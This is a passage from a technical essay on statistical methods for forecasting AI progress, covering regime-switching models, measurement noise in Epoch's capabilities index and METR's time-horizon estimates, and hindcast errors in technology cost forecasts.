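If a state continues with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) years on average, or ten years here.

Growth adds up over time, so a period in the slow state permanently lowers the level of the series. When Hamilton fitted the model to postwar US national output, the two states corresponded to expansions and recessions, and a typical recession left output permanently 3% lower.

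### One update of the filter

The filter calculates the probability of each state as new data arrive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Suppose these are the growth rates in the two states, volatility is 4 points, and the transition matrix is the one above. An analyst is 90% sure the series was in the slow state last year, and the index then rises by 14 points.

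1. **Predict the state.** Before seeing the new figure, the probability of the fast state is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.
2. **Compare the likelihoods.** With normally distributed shocks, the relative likelihood of a 14-point rise is exp(−(14 − 8)²/32) = 0.325 in the slow state and exp(−(14 − 15)²/32) = 0.969 in the fast state.
3. **Combine them.** The new probability of the fast state is (0.18 × 0.969) / (0.18 × 0.969 + 0.82 × 0.325), or 0.40.

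One year of growth close to the fast rate is therefore not enough to convince the analyst. The probability that the series is in the fast state reaches 68% after a second rise of 14 points and 84% after a third. The second rise also increases the probability that the series was already in the fast state in the first year, from 40% to 60%. Statisticians call a probability revised with later data a smoothed probability.

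In practice the analyst also has to estimate both growth rates, the volatility and the two probabilities of staying in a state. The filter calculates how likely each observation was, given the ones before it, so a computer can search for the five values that make the whole series most likely.

This works well for the US economy, which has been through many recessions. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, reports that output grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in quarters the official dating committee classed as expansions. An expansion continued into the next quarter 95% of the time, so expansions lasted 20 quarters on average. The model produced very similar estimates from output data alone.

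### One-off breaks and drifting growth rates

After the third 14-point rise, the switching model forecasts growth of 13.4 points for the next year and 12.3 points for the fifth year. The forecast moves towards the long-run average of 11.5 because a return to the slow state becomes more likely with time. A model with a single break at the start of those three years would extend the new rate indefinitely because it allows for no further change. Hamilton objects to treating breaks as fixed events because it is unclear how anyone should forecast with a model that contains past breaks but no future ones.

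In 1998, the statistician Siddhartha Chib proposed a model in which each regime ends with some probability, as in a Markov chain, but the series then moves to a new growth rate and never returns to an old one. This may suit AI better than a model of recessions, since nothing requires AI progress to return to its 2023 pace. But the forecaster then needs to know how large the next change might be as well as when it might happen. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann later extended the model to predict both from the sizes and durations of past regimes.

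The growth rate could also follow a random walk of its own. Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, use a model that connects this case to occasional breaks. Applied to growth, it is:

g(t) = μ(t) + e(t)

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + v(t)

Each year, v(t) is zero with probability 1 − p and a random amount with probability p. The growth rate never changes if p is 0, and it is a random walk if p is 1, since it then changes every year. Small values of p give long stable periods separated by breaks.

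Suppose p is 0.1 and a typical break changes growth by 5 points a year. The variance added each year is 0.1 × 5², or 2.5, the same as for a growth rate that drifts by about 1.6 points every year. In both cases, the growth rate five years ahead has a standard deviation of 3.5 points around its present value. With rare breaks, however, the growth rate has a 59% chance of not changing at all in that time, and a smaller chance of a large change. A plan that assumes the trend will continue would therefore succeed much more often than under yearly drift.

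Either kind of change makes long forecasts very uncertain, because a change in growth affects every later year. In this example, changes in growth add a standard deviation of 11.7 points to the five-year forecast of the index, and the variance they add grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. If growth can only be 8 or 15 points a year, however, the five-year gain must lie between 40 and 75 points before ordinary shocks.

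### Counting the regimes

Before using a switching model, an analyst would want to test whether the series has two growth rates. The usual method is a likelihood-ratio test, which fits a model with one growth rate and a model with two, then compares how probable each makes the data. If the extra parameters are unnecessary, twice the difference in log-likelihood normally follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples.

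That result does not hold here. If the two growth rates are equal, switching between them has no effect on the data, so the transition probabilities have no true value for the estimates to approach. Fitting the model can then produce whichever probabilities happen to match the noise best. The same problem occurs with an unknown break date, which has no meaning if there was no break.

Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024) describe further problems in *MSTest*. The standard theory assumes that the likelihood has a single rounded peak near the true values, but a switching model's likelihood can be flat in some directions and have several peaks. The probabilities may also be at their limits of 0 or 1, where the theory does not apply.

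Analysts can find the threshold by simulation, as Dickey and Fuller did for unit roots. They fit both models to artificial series with a single growth rate and record how much the second regime improves the fit by chance. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour's version searches over the unknown parameters for the least favourable case, which keeps false alarms at the intended rate even in short series. The test still has little power when there are few data.

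The Bayesian information criterion has the same problem because its justification depends on the same assumptions. Hamilton describes an alternative by Smith, Naik and Tsai that penalises regimes with few observations. For a model of average growth with observations split evenly between two regimes, their formula favours a second regime only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 9.5 with 16 observations, or about 4.5 with 100. With 16 observations, the two growth rates would have to differ by roughly three times the volatility, compared with 1.75 times in the ECI example. The formula cannot be used if either regime has four or fewer observations.

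### Rare switches and long memory

A series that switches only occasionally can also look as if its shocks fade very slowly, for the same reason that a broken trend can look like a random walk. A series has long memory if its autocorrelations fade more slowly than exponentially. For large k, the autocorrelation at lag k is proportional to k^(2d−1), where d measures how strong the memory is. A d of 0 means ordinary, quickly fading shocks, and a d of 1 means a unit root. If d is 0.4, the autocorrelation falls by only 37% between lag 10 and lag 100.

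Diebold and Inoue showed mathematically that regime switching is easily confused with long memory if there are only a few switches. They considered increasingly long series and lowered the probability of a break as the length grew, so that breaks stayed rare. In their model of occasional breaks, keeping the average number of breaks constant gives a memory parameter d of 0.5. The calculation is meant to describe what an analyst sees whenever a record contains a handful of breaks, not to suggest that real break probabilities depend on the length of a dataset.

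They then simulated 10,000 series for each case. With 100 points and a 1% chance of a break in each period, a standard test rejected a d of 0 in 36% of the series and a d of 1 in 34%, so it usually could not rule out either. With 500 points, it rejected a d of 0 in 92% of the series. It also rejected a d of 0 in 91% of 500-point series from a two-state Markov model in which each state had a 99% chance of continuing, even though that model is stationary and its d is 0. Some of the rejections in short series come from the test itself, which rejected a d of 0 in 17% of 100-point series even when breaks hardly ever happened.

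AI series are far shorter than any that Diebold and Inoue simulated. An analyst who finds that shocks to an AI index's growth fade slowly therefore cannot tell whether growth drifts every year or switched once. *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (2001), the published version of their paper, shows that the two can be confused even in very large samples if switches are rare enough.

Diebold and Inoue concluded that calling one description true and the other spurious has little value in such cases. A forecaster may even do better with the wrong model. They cite work by Clements and Krolzig in which simple autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past values, often beat switching models on short samples from a switching process. The simpler model has fewer parameters to estimate, which can matter more than having the right form.

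### One switch in four years

The ECI data used in the example above cover December 2021 to December 2025 and include 17 record scores and one estimated break. If the break is real and switches occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year, the number of switches in four years follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4λ.

The obvious estimate of λ is one switch in four years, or 0.25 a year. An exact 95% interval shows how little that estimate means. Its lower end is the rate at which even one switch would have been surprising, with a probability of 2.5%:

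1 − e^(−4λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.006

Its upper end is the rate at which a total as low as one would have been equally surprising:

e^(−4λ)(1 + 4λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 1.4

The data are compatible with average rates anywhere from one switch every 160 years to one every nine months. The chance of at least one switch in the next three years is 1 − e^(−3λ), where λ is the average number of switches per year. That chance is 53% at the central estimate but ranges from about 2% to 98% across the interval.

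Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that both states end at the same rate. In Hamilton's model each state has its own rate, and a forecaster today needs the one for the fast state. The ECI has spent about two years in that state without an observed exit, so the estimated exit rate is zero, and a fitted model would make the fast state permanent. But the 95% upper limit is about 1.5 exits a year, so the chance of an exit within three years could be anything from 0% to 99%.

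There may have been a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to examine the developer's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

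If this counts as a second switch, there have been two in about five years. The interval for the rate becomes 0.05 to 1.4 switches a year, and the chance of another within three years is between 14% and 99%. A second switch would therefore rule out the lowest rates but hardly change the upper end of the interval. The two also seem unlikely to belong in the same count, because in Epoch AI's data for all developers, the record advanced along a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

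As with unit-root tests, measuring more often would help little. Narrowing the interval requires more years or information from elsewhere.

### Borrowing information from other technologies

Other technologies have longer histories, and a forecaster could use them to estimate how often growth rates change. Suppose that a study of many technologies found an average of one switch every 20 years, with rates that varied between technologies according to an exponential distribution. This is a prior for λ, equivalent to having already seen one switch in 20 years. Adding the one switch in four years of AI data gives two switches in 24 years. The probability of another switch within three years is then:

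1 − (24/27)² = 21%

The 95% interval for λ now implies a chance between 3% and 50%, much narrower than before. But most of the information comes from the prior. If the comparison group had averaged one switch every five years instead, the same formula would give 1 − (9/12)², or 44%. The result depends on which technologies count as comparable, and the AI data provide little evidence about that. As with panel tests, pooling also works less well if many technologies changed pace together, for example in a recession.

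The transition probabilities can also depend on something observable. Filardo's *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* describes models in which the chance of a switch varies with leading indicators, such as the strength of the economy. For AI, the indicator might be the share of compute that developers spend on a new training method, or how close training runs are to a practical limit on their length.

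An analyst cannot tell from one switch which indicators help predict switches. Anything that rose sharply in 2024 would appear to predict this one, whether or not it was a cause. According to Epoch AI, within the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), used more compute to run models, and had models write out their reasoning. An analyst can still use knowledge of training methods to judge that a switch is more likely than usual, but must base the size of that adjustment on engineering evidence or judgement rather than the fitted series.

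### Naming regimes after the fact

The filter assigns probabilities to numbered states but does not explain the states. Estima, which makes statistical software, warns users that they can't use a formula to find out why a period appears to be in a particular regime. Analysts usually name the states afterwards, and a name can make a guess about the cause look like a result.

Epoch AI sorted models by hand into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning". It classed everything up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, apart from seven listed models, and everything later as reasoning. This is a sensible way to compare two kinds of model, but it does not define regimes in Hamilton's sense. A series can be in only one regime at a time, and both kinds of model were setting records within their own group between September 2024 and February 2025.

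In its break analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the change happened in April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, just after that interval ends. The date is uncertain enough that reasoning models may still explain most of the acceleration, but the break test does not show that they caused it.

The label matters for forecasts because it suggests when the regime will end. If reasoning models caused the faster growth, a forecaster might expect it to last until that method runs out of easy gains. If greater spending caused it, the forecaster would watch the budget instead. Forecasters can reduce the risk of fitting a story to the data by writing down in advance what would count as the next switch, for example two consecutive years of growth below 10 points. Otherwise, they can easily call any disappointing year a temporary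 shock and any good one a new regime.

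## How records, noise and choice of scale distort benchmark series

Nobody observes AI capability directly, so the two most widely used series consist of estimates from statistical models. Analysts often keep only the best estimate to date. These steps can create jumps, pauses and bends that would show up in a time-series test as changes in AI progress itself.

### How the two series are built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They give each AI model m a capability C(m), and each benchmark b a difficulty D(b) and a slope α(b). They then assume:

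score(m, b) = σ(α(b)[C(m) − D(b)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases. Epoch AI compares capability to a chess player's rating and difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle.

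A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as scores from enough other models connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

Because the index is fitted to all the scores together, new scores can change an old model's estimated capability. A forecaster testing a method on past data therefore needs the index as it stood at the time. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index. It now fits a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

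METR works from individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR times skilled people on each task, has AI models attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a separate curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β[log h − log t])

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so when β is small, it is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

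In a research note from March 2026, METR describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task's human time is normally the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of tasks and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

METR has changed its tasks twice in 2026. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the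 new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model's horizon may differ between the old and new tasks, so a chart that joined the two without re-estimating earlier models could show a break caused only by the change in tasks.

### Running records

A frontier series can stay flat or rise, but it never falls. Its changes are zero for a while and then jump, so they don't scatter evenly around the drift as they would in the simplest random-walk model.

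A running record is also biased upwards, because the highest scores tend to be partly luck. Suppose several models have the same true capability and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best of three scores is then too high by 0.85s on average, and the best of ten by 1.54s. If the number of close rivals and the size of the errors stay constant, the whole record is too high by a similar amount and its slope is still right. If either grows over time, the slope becomes too steep.

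The ECI data are biased toward lucky scores even before anyone picks out the frontier. When a model has results from several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest, so models tested in more settings tend to score higher.

Suppose the true frontier of the ECI rises steadily by 15 points a year, and one model at the frontier scores 3 points too high. Other models need about 2.4 months of progress to catch up, and until then the record doesn't move. The chart shows a jump followed by a stall, even though progress was steady. The error also looks like a lasting shock, because it stays in the record until another model beats that score. Plotting only the models that set records removes the flat stretches but keeps the scores that were too high by chance.

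Ho and colleagues tested how often errors of this kind could look like an acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores from models that improved at a constant pace, then looked for a steeper slope among the frontier models. They still found an apparent acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend using the procedure only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

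### Uneven releases

Noise does more damage when two models come out close together. Suppose Δ is the time between two releases in years, σ is the yearly volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the error in each score. The variance of the change between them is:

σ²Δ + 2s²

The difference between two benchmark scores combines real change with measurement error, and the error stays the same size even when the records are too close together for much real change. Gaps between records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) range from 16 to 352 days. If each score has an independent error of 1 point, the difference between two scores has an error of about 1.4 points. In yearly growth rates, that is an error of 32 points a year over the shortest gap and 1.5 over the longest. An average of the growth rates between successive records will therefore mostly reflect noise from the closest pairs.

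METR's series also has gaps because METR doesn't evaluate every model and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate. If a missing model would have set a record, the old record appears to last too long, and the jump to the next measured record includes the missing model's gain.

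### Noise and unit-root tests

How far measurement noise makes a random walk look trend-stationary depends on its size relative to the true shocks. Let y(t) be the true series, a random walk with drift b and shocks e(t), and let the measured series be x(t) = y(t) + n(t), where n(t) is an independent error with variance s². For equal time steps:

Δx(t) = b + e(t) + n(t) − n(t−1)

Cov[Δx(t), Δx(t−1)] = −s²

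The covariance is negative because n(t−1) enters one change with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. If σ² is the variance of the true shocks per step, the autocorrelation of the changes is:

−s² / (σ² + 2s²)

If the underlying series is a random walk, successive changes are uncorrelated when there is no measurement noise. As noise dominates, their correlation approaches −0.5, the value for a fixed line with independent shocks. In 1989, William Schwert showed by simulation that unit-root tests reject a true unit root far too often when changes have this pattern. The Phillips-Perron test and Dickey-Fuller tests with few lags are especially unreliable.

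METR's intervals have typically spanned a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a measurement error with standard deviation s of about 0.35 on the log scale. If the errors are independent and true horizons follow a random walk with a yearly volatility of 0.5, the autocorrelation of successive changes is −0.25 for yearly data and −0.43 for data every two months. Sampling more often therefore makes the series look more trend-stationary, even though the true horizons follow the same random walk.

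Noise also inflates the apparent volatility. With data every two months, an analyst who treated all the variation as real shocks would estimate a yearly volatility of 1.3 instead of 0.5. In principle the noise can be removed, because its effects on the variance and the covariance are linked:

σ² = Var[Δx(t)] + 2Cov[Δx(t), Δx(t−1)]

With ten or twenty points, however, the estimate of the covariance is so rough that the result can even be negative.

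These figures probably overstate the problem for METR's data, because the errors in different models' horizons are not independent. Every model attempts the same tasks, so a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises all the horizons together, and that part of the error largely cancels when calculating the change from one model to another. METR says in a note on the limits of its method that this makes comparisons between models a bit more precise than the individual horizons.

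Repeating each task more often would do little to reduce the error. If attempts were independent, the standard curve would predict that a model either always succeeds or always fails on about 60% of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens on 83%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks, not from luck on individual attempts.

### Saturation

A score on a single benchmark flattens as it approaches 100%, even if capability keeps rising steadily. Under the ECI formula, a score p rises at a rate of α × p(1 − p) per unit of capability. This rate is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0475α at 95%, about a fifth as much.

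Converting scores back to capability removes the bend but enlarges the errors. An error of one percentage point in a score of 95% changes the estimated capability about five times as much as the same error at 50%. The conversion also fails if mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%, since the formula would treat the remaining gap as a lack of capability.

The ECI can keep rising because Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks, but scores on these start at the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them so far.

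In METR's series, saturation mostly widens the margins of error. The task suite METR used in early 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a model solves many of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

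A time-series model that assumes the same error for every point puts too much weight on the latest horizons, which matter most for judging whether the trend has changed.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

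### How much METR's choices matter

In its March 2026 note, METR recalculated its horizons under several other reasonable assumptions. Most of them lowered the horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fit | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Using a different success curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
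| Leaving out public tasks | Down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, but usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | Down by roughly 25–40% for Claude Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |

The mistake was an unintended regularization penalty on steep curves, which made every model's curve too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long.

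Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it shallower. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

About 15% of the tasks were public. Excluding them cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate. A few tasks can therefore change the latest point in the series by nearly five hours, even if the scores are legitimate.

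The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, for the same reason that record scores tend to be lucky. This lengthens the estimated horizons of the strongest models especially.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but a constant error does not change the slope, as with estimates of training compute.

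Errors that depend on task length are more serious. METR has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks, so it could be overestimating or underestimating their length as a group. METR acknowledges that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that would affect the doubling time.

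### Acceleration depends on the axis

The same models can appear to improve steadily on one scale and ever faster on another. Suppose capability C rises along a straight line with slope b, and an analyst plots f(C) instead, where f is some smooth, increasing function. The models stay in the same order. But the slope of the new series is f′(C)b, and the rate at which this slope changes is:

f″(C)b²

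If f bends upwards, so does the new series. For example, plotting e^C instead of C turns the straight line into an exponential curve. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score, and that each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on their scale and an exponential curve in hours.

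Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which equal steps always mean equal improvements, so claims about exponential progress or a slowdown lack a firm basis. The ECI depends on the curve assumed to link capability to benchmark scores. Under the logistic curve, moving from 50% to 90% on a benchmark takes as large a gain in capability as moving from 90% to 98.8%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Under that line, the second move takes only about a fifth as large a gain as the first. The two versions fitted the data about equally well, with R-squared values of 0.864 and 0.868.

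Measured in hours of human work, which may seem a more natural unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, was larger than all the progress before it. Few people would describe the history of AI that way. A log scale avoids this by showing every doubling as an equal step, but treating them as equal is also an assumption.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's did. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the chart was almost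 identical to METR's original. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a record of general ability on its tasks than to one of time horizons.

Some conclusions, however, don't depend on the choice of scale. The order of the models is the same on every increasing scale, and so is the date on which a model first passes a given level. The relative size of a sudden change in pace also stays the same. If the slope of C changes from b₁ to b₂ when capability is at c, the slopes on the new scale f(C) just before and after the change are f′(c)b₁ and f′(c)b₂, so their ratio is still b₂/b₁. A sudden doubling of the pace is therefore a doubling on any smooth increasing scale.

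This is a good answer to the claim that acceleration is only a matter of presentation, but it applies only to the slopes immediately on either side of the break. AI data are so sparse that analysts have to estimate each slope over a year or more, and the scale can stretch or shrink considerably over that range. The argument also doesn't cover gradual acceleration, which a change of scale can remove. The scale itself may also have a kink, for example where short, simple tasks give way to longer ones that separate models more sharply.

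For many practical questions, the right scale depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a week can reasonably measure progress in hours, and a bend in the trend on that scale matters for the forecast. But the bend is only weak evidence about whether AI is improving faster in general.

### When two indices agree

If the ECI and METR's horizons bend at the same time, that is probably weaker evidence than two independent measurements would provide, because the two series are likely to share several sources of error.

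Both use a logistic curve, and both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these areas, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first three could agree because AI improved faster in general, or only because it improved faster at the kind of task they share.

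New tests can produce a similar effect. If benchmark developers all move to long reasoning problems at about the same time, the indices may bend together because they now measure a different mix of skills.

If the errors of two equally precise indices have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the indices reduces the standard error by only 5%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent. The second index adds about a tenth as much information as an independent one would.

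Ho and colleagues report that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in log time horizons. Much of this agreement may be spurious, because both series rise over time. Comparing the changes in each series would be a stricter test, although noise would then hide some of the real agreement.

Even two perfect indices would describe the same models, released on the same dates by the same few companies. If a lucky discovery brought a strong model's release forward by six months, both would show the jump. Their agreement would confirm that the jump was real, but not whether its effect would last, because there would still be only one history of AI progress to learn from.

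## Cost series: measuring forecast error directly

A forecaster can measure how wrong a method has been in the past instead of testing which process produced a short series. A hindcast predicts the value at a past date using only earlier data, so its error is known immediately. One short series gives few hindcasts, but dozens of series together give thousands, enough to show how errors grow with the forecast horizon. Researchers have done this for the costs of older technologies, and their results can help put margins of error on forecasts of AI costs.

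### Thousands of forecasts from short records

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These records each cover 8 to 79 years and together contain about 1,000 yearly values.

For each technology, they chose a past starting year, averaged the five yearly cost changes leading up to it, and projected the cost forward from that year at the average rate. They repeated this for every possible starting year and every horizon up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

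Many of these forecasts overlap. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for the same year share nine years of shocks, so their errors tend to be similar. Long records also count for more because they supply more forecasts, and the 79-year record of US milk costs supplies about a fifth of the total. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating many artificial copies of the dataset, making the same forecasts on each, and checking whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

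### The forecast-error formula

Pooling errors across technologies requires a common scale, because an error of 20% is large for milk and small for computer memory. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's volatility, estimated from the same five changes. They worked out how large these normalized errors should be if costs follow a random walk with drift.

Let y(T) be the logarithm of the latest cost, b the true drift, σ the true volatility, m the number of past changes used and τ the horizon in years. The forecaster estimates the drift as b̂, the average of the last m changes, and predicts y(T) + b̂τ. The actual outcome is:

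y(T+τ) = y(T) + bτ + e(T+1) + … + e(T+τ)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

τ(b − b̂) + e(T+1) + … + e(T+τ)

The first part comes from uncertainty about the drift. An average of m independent changes has variance σ²/m, and multiplying it by τ years gives τ²σ²/m. The second part is the sum of the future shocks, whose variance is τσ², as before. The two parts are independent, so their variances add up:

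σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term, which comes from uncertainty about the drift, shrinks as the record gets longer but grows faster than the τ term as the horizon gets longer. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record (τ = m), so uncertainty about the drift then accounts for half of the forecast's error variance.

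The forecaster doesn't know σ either, and has to use an estimate, s. A few changes can easily be more alike than usual, which makes s too small and the normalized error too large. With normally distributed shocks, this raises the average squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3):

average of (error / s)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For a three-year forecast from five changes, this is 2 × (3 + 1.8), or 9.6. The typical error is the square root of that, about 3.1 times the estimated volatility. With 20 changes, it is 1.12 × (3 + 0.45), or 3.9, and the typical error falls to about 2.0 times the estimated volatility. More data could not bring the typical error below √3, or about 1.7, times the volatility, because the future shocks would remain.

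Long horizons also help to distinguish a random walk from a fixed path. Suppose costs really scatter around a fixed line with independent shocks, and a forecaster uses the same method. Leaving aside the correction for estimating volatility, the average squared normalized error is then about:

1 + τ/m + (τ/m)²

With five changes and a one-year horizon, this is 1.24, close to the random walk's 1.2. At 20 years it is 21, compared with 100 for the random walk. The pooled hindcasts can therefore reveal a difference that a unit-root test on any one of these short records would probably miss, but they could not distinguish a random walk from a series that takes several decades to return to its path.

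### Larger errors than the simple model predicts

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the random-walk formula predicts, but at every horizon the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed each shock to carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = b + v(t) + θv(t−1)

A θ of 0.63 matched the forecast errors best. With this value, a shock that lowers costs by 10% on the log scale lowers them by another 6.3% the following year, and the full 16.3% drop is permanent. Cost changes in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.45.

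Correlation between shocks greatly affects the estimated chance of an unusual outcome. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Allowing for correlated shocks, they estimated a probability of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With independent shocks, the same calculation gives just over 1%.

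The model with θ = 0.63 passed their test because the distribution of real errors differed from the predicted shape by an amount that chance would often produce (p-values from 0.16 to 0.21). This is limited support, since they had chosen θ to fit the size of the same errors. Still, a single value had to work at 20 different horizons, and there was no guarantee that any value would.

Estimating θ from each technology's own record and averaging the results gave only 0.25, a value the test rejected. Yearly averages could account for part of this lower figure. Averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes correlated even if the underlying shocks are independent. This correlation can be as high as 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is harder to explain. Short records give poor estimates of θ, but the higher value may also reflect occasional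 changes in drift, which the model leaves out.

Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some of the records, but the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. As they lengthened the window of past data from 4 changes to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as they would if the drift were constant. If growth rates had changed often, older data would have been misleading and longer windows would have helped less.

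The forecasts had no significant bias at horizons up to 11 years, but beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted. Few records are long enough to test these longer horizons, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

### Faster progress, larger shocks

Technologies that improve faster also have more volatile costs. Across the dataset, Farmer and Lafond fitted this line, with an R-squared of 0.87:

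volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of decline

On the log scale, a technology whose cost falls by 0.10 a year should have a volatility of about 0.10, and one whose cost falls by 0.50 a year should have a volatility of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect faster-improving technologies to be more volatile. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

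Because of this relationship, fast progress makes a future price harder to predict but hardly affects how well we can predict when the price will reach a given level. Dividing the accumulated shocks by the drift converts an error in price into an error in time. If volatility is about 0.76 times the drift, the timing error at a five-year horizon has a standard deviation of 0.76 × √5, or about 1.7 years, however fast the technology improves. Correlated shocks and uncertainty about the drift would add to this error.

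### What choosing successful technologies leaves out

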